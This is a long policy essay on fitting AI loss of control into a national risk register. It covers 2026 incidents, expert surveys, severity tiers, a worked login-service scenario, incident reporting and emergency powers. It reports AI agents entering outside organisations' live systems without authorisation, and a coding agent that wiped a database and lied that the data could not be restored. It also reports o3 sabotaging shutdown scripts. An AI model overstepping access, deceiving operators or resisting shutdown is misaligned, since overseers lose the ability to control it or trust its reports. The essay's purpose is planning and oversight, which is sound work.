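An official writing a register entry for a sudden loss of control would have little to work from. Coastal flood planners have the surge of 1953 and many lesser floods, but the public record of AI agents breaking into outside organisations on their own more or less begins in July 2026. The agents' abilities change within months, so an estimate could be out of date long before the end of a two-year assessment period. There is also no agreed boundary between plausible accidents and extreme ones.

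Specialists disagree on what loss of control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to people losing the ability to direct a model reliably, which on a broad reading covers this incident. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the incident because control was easy to regain.

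### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into computer systems. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and closed the test off from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got out anyway and went to Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Their campaign lasted about four and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

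The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the site's public models. OpenAI later found that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services.

This incident makes it plausible that agents will leave a closed environment, enter another company's live systems and stay active for days without anyone wanting them to. It is much weaker evidence that agents would shut a service down or survive an attempt to stop them. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test. Hugging Face's security team stopped the activity, and OpenAI then deactivated the more capable of the models involved, a research prototype.

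Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported similar incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An ordinary setup mistake was enough to cause these incidents, without the models having to escape from a test environment. A developer can also overlook such incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search of its records missed a fourth case.

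Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. This may be the most useful of the cases for planners, because businesses also deliberately give agents internet access.

These cases are hard to turn into a useful rate. Anthropic first searched 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and the total rose only to four, or one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, and neither is an annual probability. No one knows how many agents will be at work in two years, either.

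The number of known cases also depends on which developers look for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) ask in *AI and the Future of National Security*, an American think tank report, whether the cluster of incidents means that models have crossed a shared threshold of ability or is a coincidence. The cluster could also have appeared because one disclosure led other companies to search their records. In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether they are adequate. Without common rules, a developer that searches thoroughly will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search at all.

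Another objection is that all these tests ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. That is a good reason to lower the estimated likelihood of a similar incident on a developer's own commercial service. It is less reassuring for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs one can leave the guardrails out.

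The incidents are more useful for estimating severity than likelihood. Insurers sometimes change one detail of a real event to see how much worse it could have been, and a risk owner can do the same here. If the agents' task had led them to alter Hugging Face's live records instead of looking for test answers, the company might have had to take its service offline while staff worked out which records they could trust. The agents would probably not have needed greater ability to do this.

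### What capability tests add

In a capability evaluation, testers set an AI system tasks under controlled conditions and record how far it gets. The AI Security Institute's tests had shown models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol becoming better at sustaining long, complicated cyber operations. OpenAI wrote that the July incident implied these "theoretical capabilities" also applied in the real world. That makes it harder to dismiss the next test results as artificial.

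A risk owner can use such tests to judge which scenarios are too extreme to include. If no model could keep an operation going for more than an hour, a scenario lasting several days would be far-fetched. Once several models can keep one going for days, the scenario is at least technically possible. Models that fail today may succeed within the next two years, so the owner also has to guess how fast the scores will rise.

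The tests provide much less evidence about likelihood, because an agent that can cause an outage may rarely do so. To estimate how often agents will cause one, officials would need to know what tasks people give them, what systems they can reach and how closely people monitor them. Stix and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed which abilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous. Officials therefore cannot use a test score to decide when the scenario has become plausible.

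Evaluators often remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do. Like the unmitigated pandemic scenario, the result is a reasonable starting point if officials note in the entry that it assumes no safeguards. If an official combined the ability of a model without safeguards with the number of models in use that have them, the resulting figure would not accurately describe either kind of model.

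### What experts think, and what they were asked

The largest recent attempt to collect expert judgements on AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced alarming estimates. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each of 24 areas of risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

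In 18 of the 24 areas, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no further measures specific to AI. With "pragmatic" measures, five areas stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. For AI systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, the average chance fell from about 17% to 9%.

However, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Together, the first two thresholds value a life at only $100,000, about a tenth of the lowest value implied by the old British impact scale. An expert thinking of money would therefore call an incident catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than one thinking of deaths. The harm could also occur anywhere in the world, whereas a British register measures harm to Britain.

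The areas also overlap. If 18 areas were independent and each had a 10% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.9^{18}$, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way, because one disaster could count in several areas.

The choice of respondents may also have affected the estimates. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, referrals and a self-nomination form. In the two channels where they could count invitations, 163 of the 826 people invited took part. Participants rated only areas in which they claimed expertise, which left as few as 34 answers for some areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may worry about AI more than other experts do, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability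 of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%, but those estimates were for events on the scale of 800 million deaths. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from the respondents and how much from the definition of catastrophe.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed a group closer to government. They invited 350 American national security specialists, and 111 completed the survey, most of them current or former officials. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents finished on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so news of it can't explain their answers.

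If the yearly risk were constant, 33% over ten years would be about 8% over two. But the question set no minimum harm, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from a runaway coding agent to the end of civilisation. The same respondents were much less worried about an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 26% of them put its chance at 10% or more. Most must therefore think AI could escape control without a disaster on that scale.

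The sample has familiar weaknesses. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and every respondent was based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. Tkeshelashvili is also one of the Delphi study's many contributing authors, so the two projects draw on overlapping circles and aren't fully independent confirmation of each other.

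Even a careful survey can be exaggerated when its results are summarized. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, although they put the chance at only one in three. The report also highlights that 61% judged the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they would accept, but that is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

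These surveys are reasonable grounds for taking the risk seriously, but officials can't copy their percentages into a register. A usable question would describe the scenario itself, so that experts who gave different answers would at least be disagreeing about the same event. Officials could ask, for example, "What is the chance that, within two years, AI agents acting against their operators' intentions will put a service used by a large part of the UK out of action for at least five working days?"

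### Tracing a path from fault to harm

Breaking the accident into steps can make that question easier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* starts with a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, and follows it through an event to its consequences. For an outage, the hazard might be a group of agents that can find weaknesses in live systems. The event would be the agents changing a provider's system without permission. The consequence would be that the provider shuts the system down and its customers can't work.

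This lets officials look for evidence on each step separately. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that agents can get into another company's systems. They provide little evidence of what happens when a widely used service stops, but officials can get that from ordinary IT failures, such as the global outage of July 2024. A risk owner can combine the two and then has to guess only about the steps in between. Officials can also find a way to prevent the accident at each step, such as limiting what an agent can reach or keeping a spare copy of the service.

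A detailed path can also mislead. Readers tend to find a vivid story convincing, although every added condition makes it less probable. Five independent steps with a 50% chance each have only a 3% chance of all happening. But if the steps are related, multiplying their average probabilities can understate the risk. For example, a developer that monitors its agents badly is more likely both to let them escape and to leave them running for days. A single sequence of steps will also miss accidents in which several small faults combine, which are common in tightly connected systems.

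### Three degrees of loss of control

A pathway can stop at almost any amount of harm, so officials still have to choose how bad the scenario should be. Stix and colleagues offer three degrees of severity:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
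- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

The threshold between a deviation and the bounded degree comes from the American national risk assessment of 2011. That assessment counted a cyber attack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The choice matters because the same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident looks like a deviation under either threshold, based on the harm reported so far.

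The researchers reviewed 130 works on the dangers of AI and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They classed eight of these as bounded and four as strict. They used the estimated cost to represent both how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to stop. This is a serious limitation for emergency planners, because an agent that did little damage but that nobody could switch off would count as a deviation, even though responders would want to know about it early.

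There is a good case for basing the reasonable worst case on a bounded loss of control. Most deviations are too small to need central government, and after a strict loss of control nobody would be left to carry out the plan. In a bounded loss of control, responders can still help, for example by isolating systems, restoring services and looking after people who depend on those services.

However, the bounded degree is too broad to specify a scenario, because it covers incidents ranging from $1.4 billion in cost to just short of extinction. The cheapest of the 12 concrete scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than twenty times the lower limit, so the literature has no costed example of the moderately bad accident that a government is most likely to face first.

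A bounded event is by definition one that people contain, so planners who use the bounded degree are assuming that containment will work. British officials made a similar assumption about new diseases in 2019, when they expected contact tracing to work and wrote a scenario with 200 deaths. Planners should therefore allow for containment failing, and estimate what happens if it takes three times as long.

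The third objection is that officials would be leaving out the strict degree because they can't plan for it, not because it is improbable enough to ignore. Most of the American respondents put the chance of AI causing extinction within 50 years below 1%. But even a 0.1% chance, spread evenly over that period, is about 1 in 50,000 a year, twice the old British threshold for considering an accident. Such guesses are very uncertain, and most of the risk may lie in later decades. Still, a government would struggle to justify excluding the strict degree as "implausible" under its own rules.

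On balance, planners should look for a scenario within the bounded degree, starting at its lower end. They should state in the entry that it leaves out something worse, and explain why.

### What to do about the strict degree

Emergency response could help with a strict loss of control only at the beginning, while people could still stop it. After that, more hospital beds or better continuity plans would achieve nothing. But in that early stage, the event might look like a bounded loss of control or a deviation. A response team therefore needs to know which signs mean it should treat an incident as more than an outage, such as agents restarting after their developer switched them off.

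Efforts have to focus on prevention. Because nobody can say which abilities are dangerous, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that books hospital appointments, for example, doesn't need permission to create accounts for other agents. They also recommend testing systems before deployment and monitoring them closely afterwards. These measures don't depend on knowing the exact chance of catastrophe, but they cost money and reduce convenience, so governments would still have to decide how much to require.

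A reverse stress test suits this problem better than a reasonable worst case because it doesn't require officials to agree on a death toll or probability. They would start by assuming that nobody can switch an AI system off, and work out what access, money and permissions the system would have needed to reach that point. They could then check whether any existing system has them.

A separate prevention entry could record the strict degree, with someone responsible for it. The entry would also need to cover other countries, since Stix and colleagues point out that a failure in one could affect all of them.

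### A worked entry: agents disrupt a shared service

The entry below is an example of a scenario at the lower end of the bounded degree. A dagger (†) marks each invented number and each result calculated from one.

An imaginary company handles logins for British hospitals, councils, banks and shops. An AI developer's agents, working on a long software task, go beyond their instructions and enter the company's systems. Nobody has told them to do harm. They change account settings for four days† before staff realise that the faults have a single cause. The company can no longer tell which accounts are genuine, so it shuts the service down for five working days† and then runs it at reduced capacity for another ten†.

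The scenario assumes that the developer cooperates and stops its agents within 24 hours† of the first call, that the company has clean backups, that no hostile state takes advantage of the confusion, and that 2 million† workers, about 6%† of the workforce, rely on the service.

For the economic cost, suppose each of those workers normally produces £200† a day and loses half† of that during the shutdown and a tenth† during the recovery:

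- Shutdown: 2 million × £200 × 50% × 5 days = £1.0 billion†.
- Recovery: 2 million × £200 × 10% × 10 days = £0.4 billion†.
- Repairs and checks: £0.2 billion†.

The total of £1.6 billion† is about $2.1 billion† at recent exchange rates, roughly one and a half times the American threshold for a national event. The table shows scores for the harm on the NSRA's seven dimensions. The scores for deaths and cost are based on the thresholds published in 2020, and the other five are judgements.

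| Dimension | Harm in the scenario | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 30† deaths, mainly from delayed treatment | 2† |
| Essential services | Hospitals in a third† of the country use paper records; some wages and benefits arrive late | 4† |
| Economy | £1.6 billion† | 4† |
| Public behaviour | People withdraw extra cash and distrust official messages | 2† |
| Security | Some police staff lose access to their systems; credentials may have leaked | 3† |
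| International order | A short dispute over access to the foreign developer's records | 1† |
| Environment | No significant harm | 0† |

If the most severe consequences decide the overall score, the scenario gets 4†.

The likelihood estimate covers two years, as it does for malicious threats. The scenario excludes AI agents that attack because a human told them to, since the existing entries on cyber attacks cover those.

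| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases worldwide in which agents enter an outside organisation's live systems against their operators' intentions | 10† | 22† | 50† |
| Share that reach a provider on which much of Britain depends | 5%† | 7%† | 10%† |
| Share of those in which the provider shuts down | 2%† | 4.5%† | 10%† |
| Share of shutdowns that last five working days or more | 10%† | 17%† | 30%† |
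| Chance of at least one such event in two years | 0.1%† | 1.2%† | 14%† |

The first row starts from the five cases of this kind that came to light between July and September 2026, one involving OpenAI and four involving Anthropic. The low figure assumes that developers fix their test environments. The high figure assumes that far more businesses use agents, and OpenAI itself expects such incidents to become more common. The second row is low because few companies are used by so many others, though the Hugging Face case shows that agents may seek out a platform where many people store things. The third is low because the known cases mainly involved unauthorised access, not long outages. In the last row, large providers usually recover quickly, but here they would have to check everything the agents had accessed.

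A range of 0.1 to 14%† is too wide to be very useful, since it touches four of the five likelihood bands. It is also misleading in the way Hine criticised after swine flu, because it combines four low guesses at one end and four high ones at the other. If the four uncertainties are independent, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 4.4%†. The middle estimate of 1.2%† scores 3†, and the lower part of the range would score 2†. The uncertainties may not be independent, because a careless developer could make several steps worse at once, so the entry should carry a low confidence rating.

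Two variations would change the response. In the first, copies of the agents keep running elsewhere after the developer switches off the originals, and the company has to shut down repeatedly. It loses 15† working days instead of five, and the total cost rises to £3.6 billion†. The economic score stays at 4†, although the harm more than doubles. This version might be a tenth† as likely as the main one, because OpenAI and Hugging Face managed to stop the agents in July. Responders would need help from hosting companies and probably from foreign governments.

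In the second variation the service never goes down. The agents change who can see and alter which records, and nobody notices for three weeks†. Some doctors and payment clerks act on wrong information, and 60† people die, which raises the human welfare score to 3†. Continuity plans for an outage wouldn't start, so somebody would have to decide to switch off a service that appears to be working.

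For the main scenario, planners would need:

- a contact at the developer who answers at any hour and can stop the agents
- a list of the British organisations that use the service, with hospitals and emergency services first in line for reconnection
- a way for hospitals to confirm who their staff are, and to give out medicines, for five days† without the service
- analysts with AI tools that they can run themselves, to find out what the agents did

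The last item comes directly from the July incident. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An analyst who spent one minute† on each event would need about 280 hours† to read them all. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about gaps in defences against AI threats, respondents most often named speed of response. The entry can't settle the legal question of who could order an unwilling developer to stop its agents.

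The entry would expire on 30 June 2027†, about six months after it was written. Its owner should replace it sooner if agents cause a long outage anywhere, if tests show a sharp rise in what agents can do, or if investigators publish important new findings about the 2026 incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to examine the Claude cases independently. The likelihood and impact scores would lapse on the expiry date unless the owner had renewed them. The hospital's paper procedures and the contact list would stay in force, because they would be just as useful after a faulty software update.

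## From an AI scenario to plans, exercises and powers

The login-service scenario ended with a short list of needs, such as a contact at the developer who can stop the agents at any hour. The list is of little use unless people can spot an incident, report it and decide what to do, and have the means to do it. They also need practice. On 12 October 2026 the British government announced work on several of these steps. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) include a study of how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and a way to identify and report near misses. They also include possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would widen the security duties of companies that provide essential and digital services.

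Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the minister's pledges went far enough. Most were to "explore" or "look at" something. The firmest was to extend two pilots in which officials had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems.

### Noticing that something is wrong

During the Cold War, intelligence agencies tried to detect an attack before it began by listing what an enemy would probably do first, such as moving troops, and watching for it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI. It defines an indicator as a behaviour that could signal movement towards a loss of control, and an indication as evidence that an AI system has behaved that way. For example, resisting shutdown is an indicator. Palisade Research, a safety group, found an indication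 of this when OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials.

They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to obey
- manipulation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding errors
- acquiring resources without permission, such as access to a restricted network
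- goal misgeneralization, where a system learns the wrong goal in training and the mistake shows only in new situations
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

A scale of warning levels then summarises how far these behaviours have spread.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
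| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

The scale could help with gradual loss of control, which has no obvious starting point for an emergency plan. But it is hard to apply, because it is unclear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or just one. One of the examples is the coding agent that wiped a company's database, invented more than 4,000 user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in its behavior. If three indicators are enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025 because of an accident that they call isolated and quickly contained. The Hugging Face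 intrusion is also hard to place, since it began in a controlled test but reached another company's live systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on today's level.

They also don't attach actions to the levels, although they promise practical measures in later publications. Responders need narrower signs, each linked to an action by a particular person or organisation. For the login service, the signs might look like this.

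| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| A developer finds that its agents have entered an outside company's systems | The AI Security Institute checks which British services depend on that company |
| Agents change settings at the login company | The company calls the developer, and hospitals get their paper forms ready |
| The activity continues after the developer has switched the agents off | Ministers meet, and hosting companies look for copies and cut them off |
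| Nothing new happens for seven days, and staff have replaced every affected password | The company reconnects its customers, hospitals first |

The early actions use few resources, so a false alarm would waste little. This is useful because, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn, AI systems can act faster than people can respond and may already be in wide use by Level 4.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

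Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already grades cyber incidents on a scale whose top three categories run from "significant incident" to "national cyber emergency". Of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review, 204 fell into these categories, according to POST, Parliament's science office. The same scale could be used for an incident caused by AI agents, if someone reported it.

The likelihood estimate is the weakest part of an AI entry. For the login service, it rested on five published cases. Regular reports of near misses would improve the estimate by letting officials see whether such cases were becoming more frequent.

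It is difficult to decide what counts as a near miss. Agents constantly run into blocked websites and refused permissions, and an official who received a report of each one would learn very little. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a definition. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave a closed test, an escape would count even if the agents did no harm outside.

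Under this proposal, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and demand access to the model and technical records to find the cause.

A developer could weaken such a system by making vague claims, which would leave the developer with less to report. The proposal also requires a case only before public release, but the more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype. To cover a similar incident, the rules would have to include models that developers are still testing.

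British ministers have started to legislate. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the cyber bill, meant to help the government understand AI-related incidents and prevent repeats. The details would come in secondary legislation after a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. An earlier change broadens the test for when essential services and digital providers must report cyber incidents, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

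In the United States, researchers were urging the federal government by 2024 to prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism and pandemics. They used three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. A Senate bill of September 2025 also named loss of control as a risk for the Department of Energy to evaluate. But the laws that now require developers to report AI incidents came from the states. The Future Society, a policy group that works on AI emergencies, lists California, New York and the European Union as the three jurisdictions with such requirements.

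California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Those that sign the Act's code of practice have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cyber security breach.

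Most of these deadlines allow governments to learn from an incident but not to stop it. If OpenAI had noticed the Hugging Face intrusion at the start and taken five days to report it, the report would have arrived after the agents' campaign had ended. The Future Society warns that "reporting is not response". No American federal plan sets out what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

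### Who decides, and with what powers

In February 2026 a British parliamentarian asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan replied in March by describing the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. He did not say who would take charge. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre have since begun to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but neither is a regulator, so neither can order a company to switch off a model.

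The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had proposed a fuller system in September 2025. It has four stages, modelled on Britain's approach to biological security, which Gevao sets out in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*:

- **Anticipation:** the government obtains information about threats from frontier AI and uses it to assess risks and plan scenarios.
- **Prevention:** the government and companies manage known threats with proportionate measures.
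- **Preparation:** the whole of society, including leading AI companies, regularly tests how ready it is.
- **Response:** the government has strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly in an emergency.

Ministers would be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the centre's report, told TIME that without new powers officials might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything". He doubted that laws written 20 or 50 years ago were the best way to deal with AI. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, but they would have to draft them during the incident.

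The centre accepts that Britain can't decide which models American companies release, and it concentrates on the consequences. That is realistic, but Britain's lack of control over foreign companies also weakens the emergency powers, because an order only works if the company obeys. Ministers could threaten to shut the company out of the British market, but a ban would also hurt its British customers, and the incident might be over before a court had heard the case.

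Switching a model off can also do harm. If a third of hospitals relied on it to write up patients' notes, ministers would cause an outage by blocking it. They need to know who depends on a model before they restrict it. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords had called for a power to shut down dangerous systems, and that others wanted British firms to rely less on foreign technology as well. A hospital with a second supplier could follow a shutdown order with much less damage.

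The government is moving towards some of these powers. Howse reported in September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) explained that late amendments to the cyber bill would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Such a power is most useful before an emergency, when an essential service still has time to find another supplier.

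Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected to a new clause that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The worry is reasonable, because a power written for disasters can become a routine way to pressure companies. Parliament could limit the emergency powers by naming who may use them and making each order expire. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act lapse after 30 days, which would be long enough for most AI incidents.

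Agreements with other countries would help where British law can't reach. Chatham House, a think tank on international affairs, recommends drafting them in advance, since governments in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch. For example, Britain and the United States could agree now on who may ask an American developer to stop its agents and what evidence the developer must keep. Chatham House also recommends diplomatic back-channels and regular contact between technical experts.

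China would be an obvious partner for such contacts, and it has already done some formal planning. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, nine months after the first draft. A year earlier, prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, had joined foreign colleagues in calling on governments to create institutions for AI emergencies. The guide gives foreign officials something specific to discuss with their Chinese counterparts, though it doesn't show that companies or officials could respond in time.

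### Rehearsing the response

Governments have little practice with AI emergencies. In June 2024 the American cyber security agency, CISA, held a four-hour exercise with companies about a cyber incident in a system that used AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work, has run two exercises that included elements of a loss of control. They report that the exercises exposed a gap in people's understanding of its possible consequences. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants officials to hold exercises regularly. The October announcement promised new expertise and capabilities but did not mention exercises.

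Exercise Cygnus started too late in its imaginary pandemic for participants to practise stopping the virus. An AI exercise should begin before participants know that AI is involved, perhaps with a few hospitals reporting that doctors can't log in. Participants would then have to connect the reports, decide whom to call and decide whether to shut down a service they had doubts about.

Officials can test parts of the plan at almost no cost. For example, they could ring the developer's emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop an agent. If it took nine hours and the plan assumed one, they would need to revise the plan.

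### Testing a plan against five futures

A single scenario can't show whether a plan would still work if AI developed differently. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, describes five possible worlds. Officials built them from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty.

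The method dates from 2023, when officials drew up an earlier set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. They started with five uncertainties and took two extremes for each, which gave $2^5 = 32$ combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, officials made job losses a separate uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios.

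To test a policy, officials ask how it would perform in each world, what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. The table applies this test to one item from the login entry, a contact at the developer who can stop the developer's agents. The descriptions come from the Government Office for Science, and the answers in the last column are judgements.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Would the contact help? |
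|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, AI often has limited access, and security measures contain most harms | Yes, but responders would rarely need it |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but openly available models are nearly as good as closed ones, and rogue systems sometimes cause outages | Often not, because a developer can't stop copies that other people run |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people still supervise it, and allies share safety standards | Yes, and the standards could require every developer to have one |
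| Transformation Economy | Two American companies make the leading systems, and most businesses depend on them | Yes, but stopping one system could disrupt much of the economy |
| Take-Off | The leading system secretly resists control and runs critical services | Probably not, because the developer may not realise that anything is wrong |

The contact is worth having because it takes little effort to arrange and would help in three of the five worlds. But the test also shows that the login entry left out two needs. In Open Frontier, responders would need to reach the companies that rent out computers. In Transformation Economy, hospitals would need a way to work without AI while thousands of other organisations were in the same position. Officials can start on both now without knowing which world will come about.

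Open Frontier also illustrates how slower progress could still be dangerous. Its AI systems are as limited as those in Slow Burn, yet rogue ones have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. The different outcome comes from who can run the models and how much access people give them.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and says the real future will mix elements of several. A minister therefore can't use them to decide how much to spend, and a department can usually find a scenario that supports the policy it already favours. The scenarios also lack planning assumptions, such as how many days logins would be unavailable. A reasonable worst case does give a hospital a number to prepare for, but it covers only one kind of accident in one possible future.

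The two methods work better together. Officials could use the five futures to choose which accidents to describe, and then write a worst case with numbers for each. One entry might cover agents that their developer can switch off, and another might cover copies of a downloaded model that nobody can recall. Both sets of documents would need regular updates. For example, agents in Slow Burn "can surprise operators by deleting emails or documents", but OpenAI's agents had done considerably worse within about a month of publication.

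### Working back from failure in an ambulance control room

A reverse stress test suits a service whose managers know its limits better than they know AI. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an ambulance control room receives 100 emergency calls an hour and has ten people to answer them. An AI system listens, suggests how urgent each case is and fills in the record. A call takes four minutes with the system and ten without it.

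The managers first define failure as callers waiting more than ten minutes. With the AI system, ten people can handle 150 calls an hour. Without it they can handle only 60 of the 100 that arrive, so the queue grows by 40 an hour. After 15 minutes, ten callers are waiting. The staff answer one call a minute, so a new caller then has to wait ten minutes. Real calls arrive unevenly, so this could happen sooner.

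Next they list events that could take the system away for 15 minutes:

- The supplier has an ordinary outage.
- The developer withdraws the model because its agents have misbehaved somewhere else.
- Ministers order companies to restrict access to it.
- The control room's staff can't log in.

Responders might do two of these on purpose to stop an AI incident. The managers would be unlikely to find them by asking how AI might attack an ambulance service.

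They can then work out what would prevent the failure. Ten people can spend a total of 600 minutes on calls each hour, so they can keep up with 100 calls an hour if the average call takes no more than six minutes. The managers could train staff to use a short set of printed questions, switch the AI system off during a quiet hour and see whether calls stay within that average. Without shorter calls, they would need 17 people, and seven extra staff are unlikely to arrive within a quarter of an hour.

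The service can also fail without a queue. The system might keep running but wrongly rate one life-threatening call an hour as routine, and the six-minute standard would not help those patients. If a nurse rechecked a random 5% of calls, it would take 20 hours on average to find the first mistake, and by then about 20 patients would have waited too long. The managers could find mistakes sooner by having more calls rechecked, or by looking first at patients who ring back because they are getting worse.

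### Common plans or a separate one for AI?

Most of the ambulance managers' precautions would be just as useful after a power cut or a faulty update. This is the main argument for planning around common consequences, and it is strongest for small organisations. A small council can't maintain separate plans for a cyber attack, a software fault and a runaway agent.

The case for a separate plan depends largely on speed. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments usually deal with. If the number of affected organisations doubled every three hours, it would grow 16-fold while ministers took 12 hours to reach a decision, and measures that would have worked at the start might no longer work.

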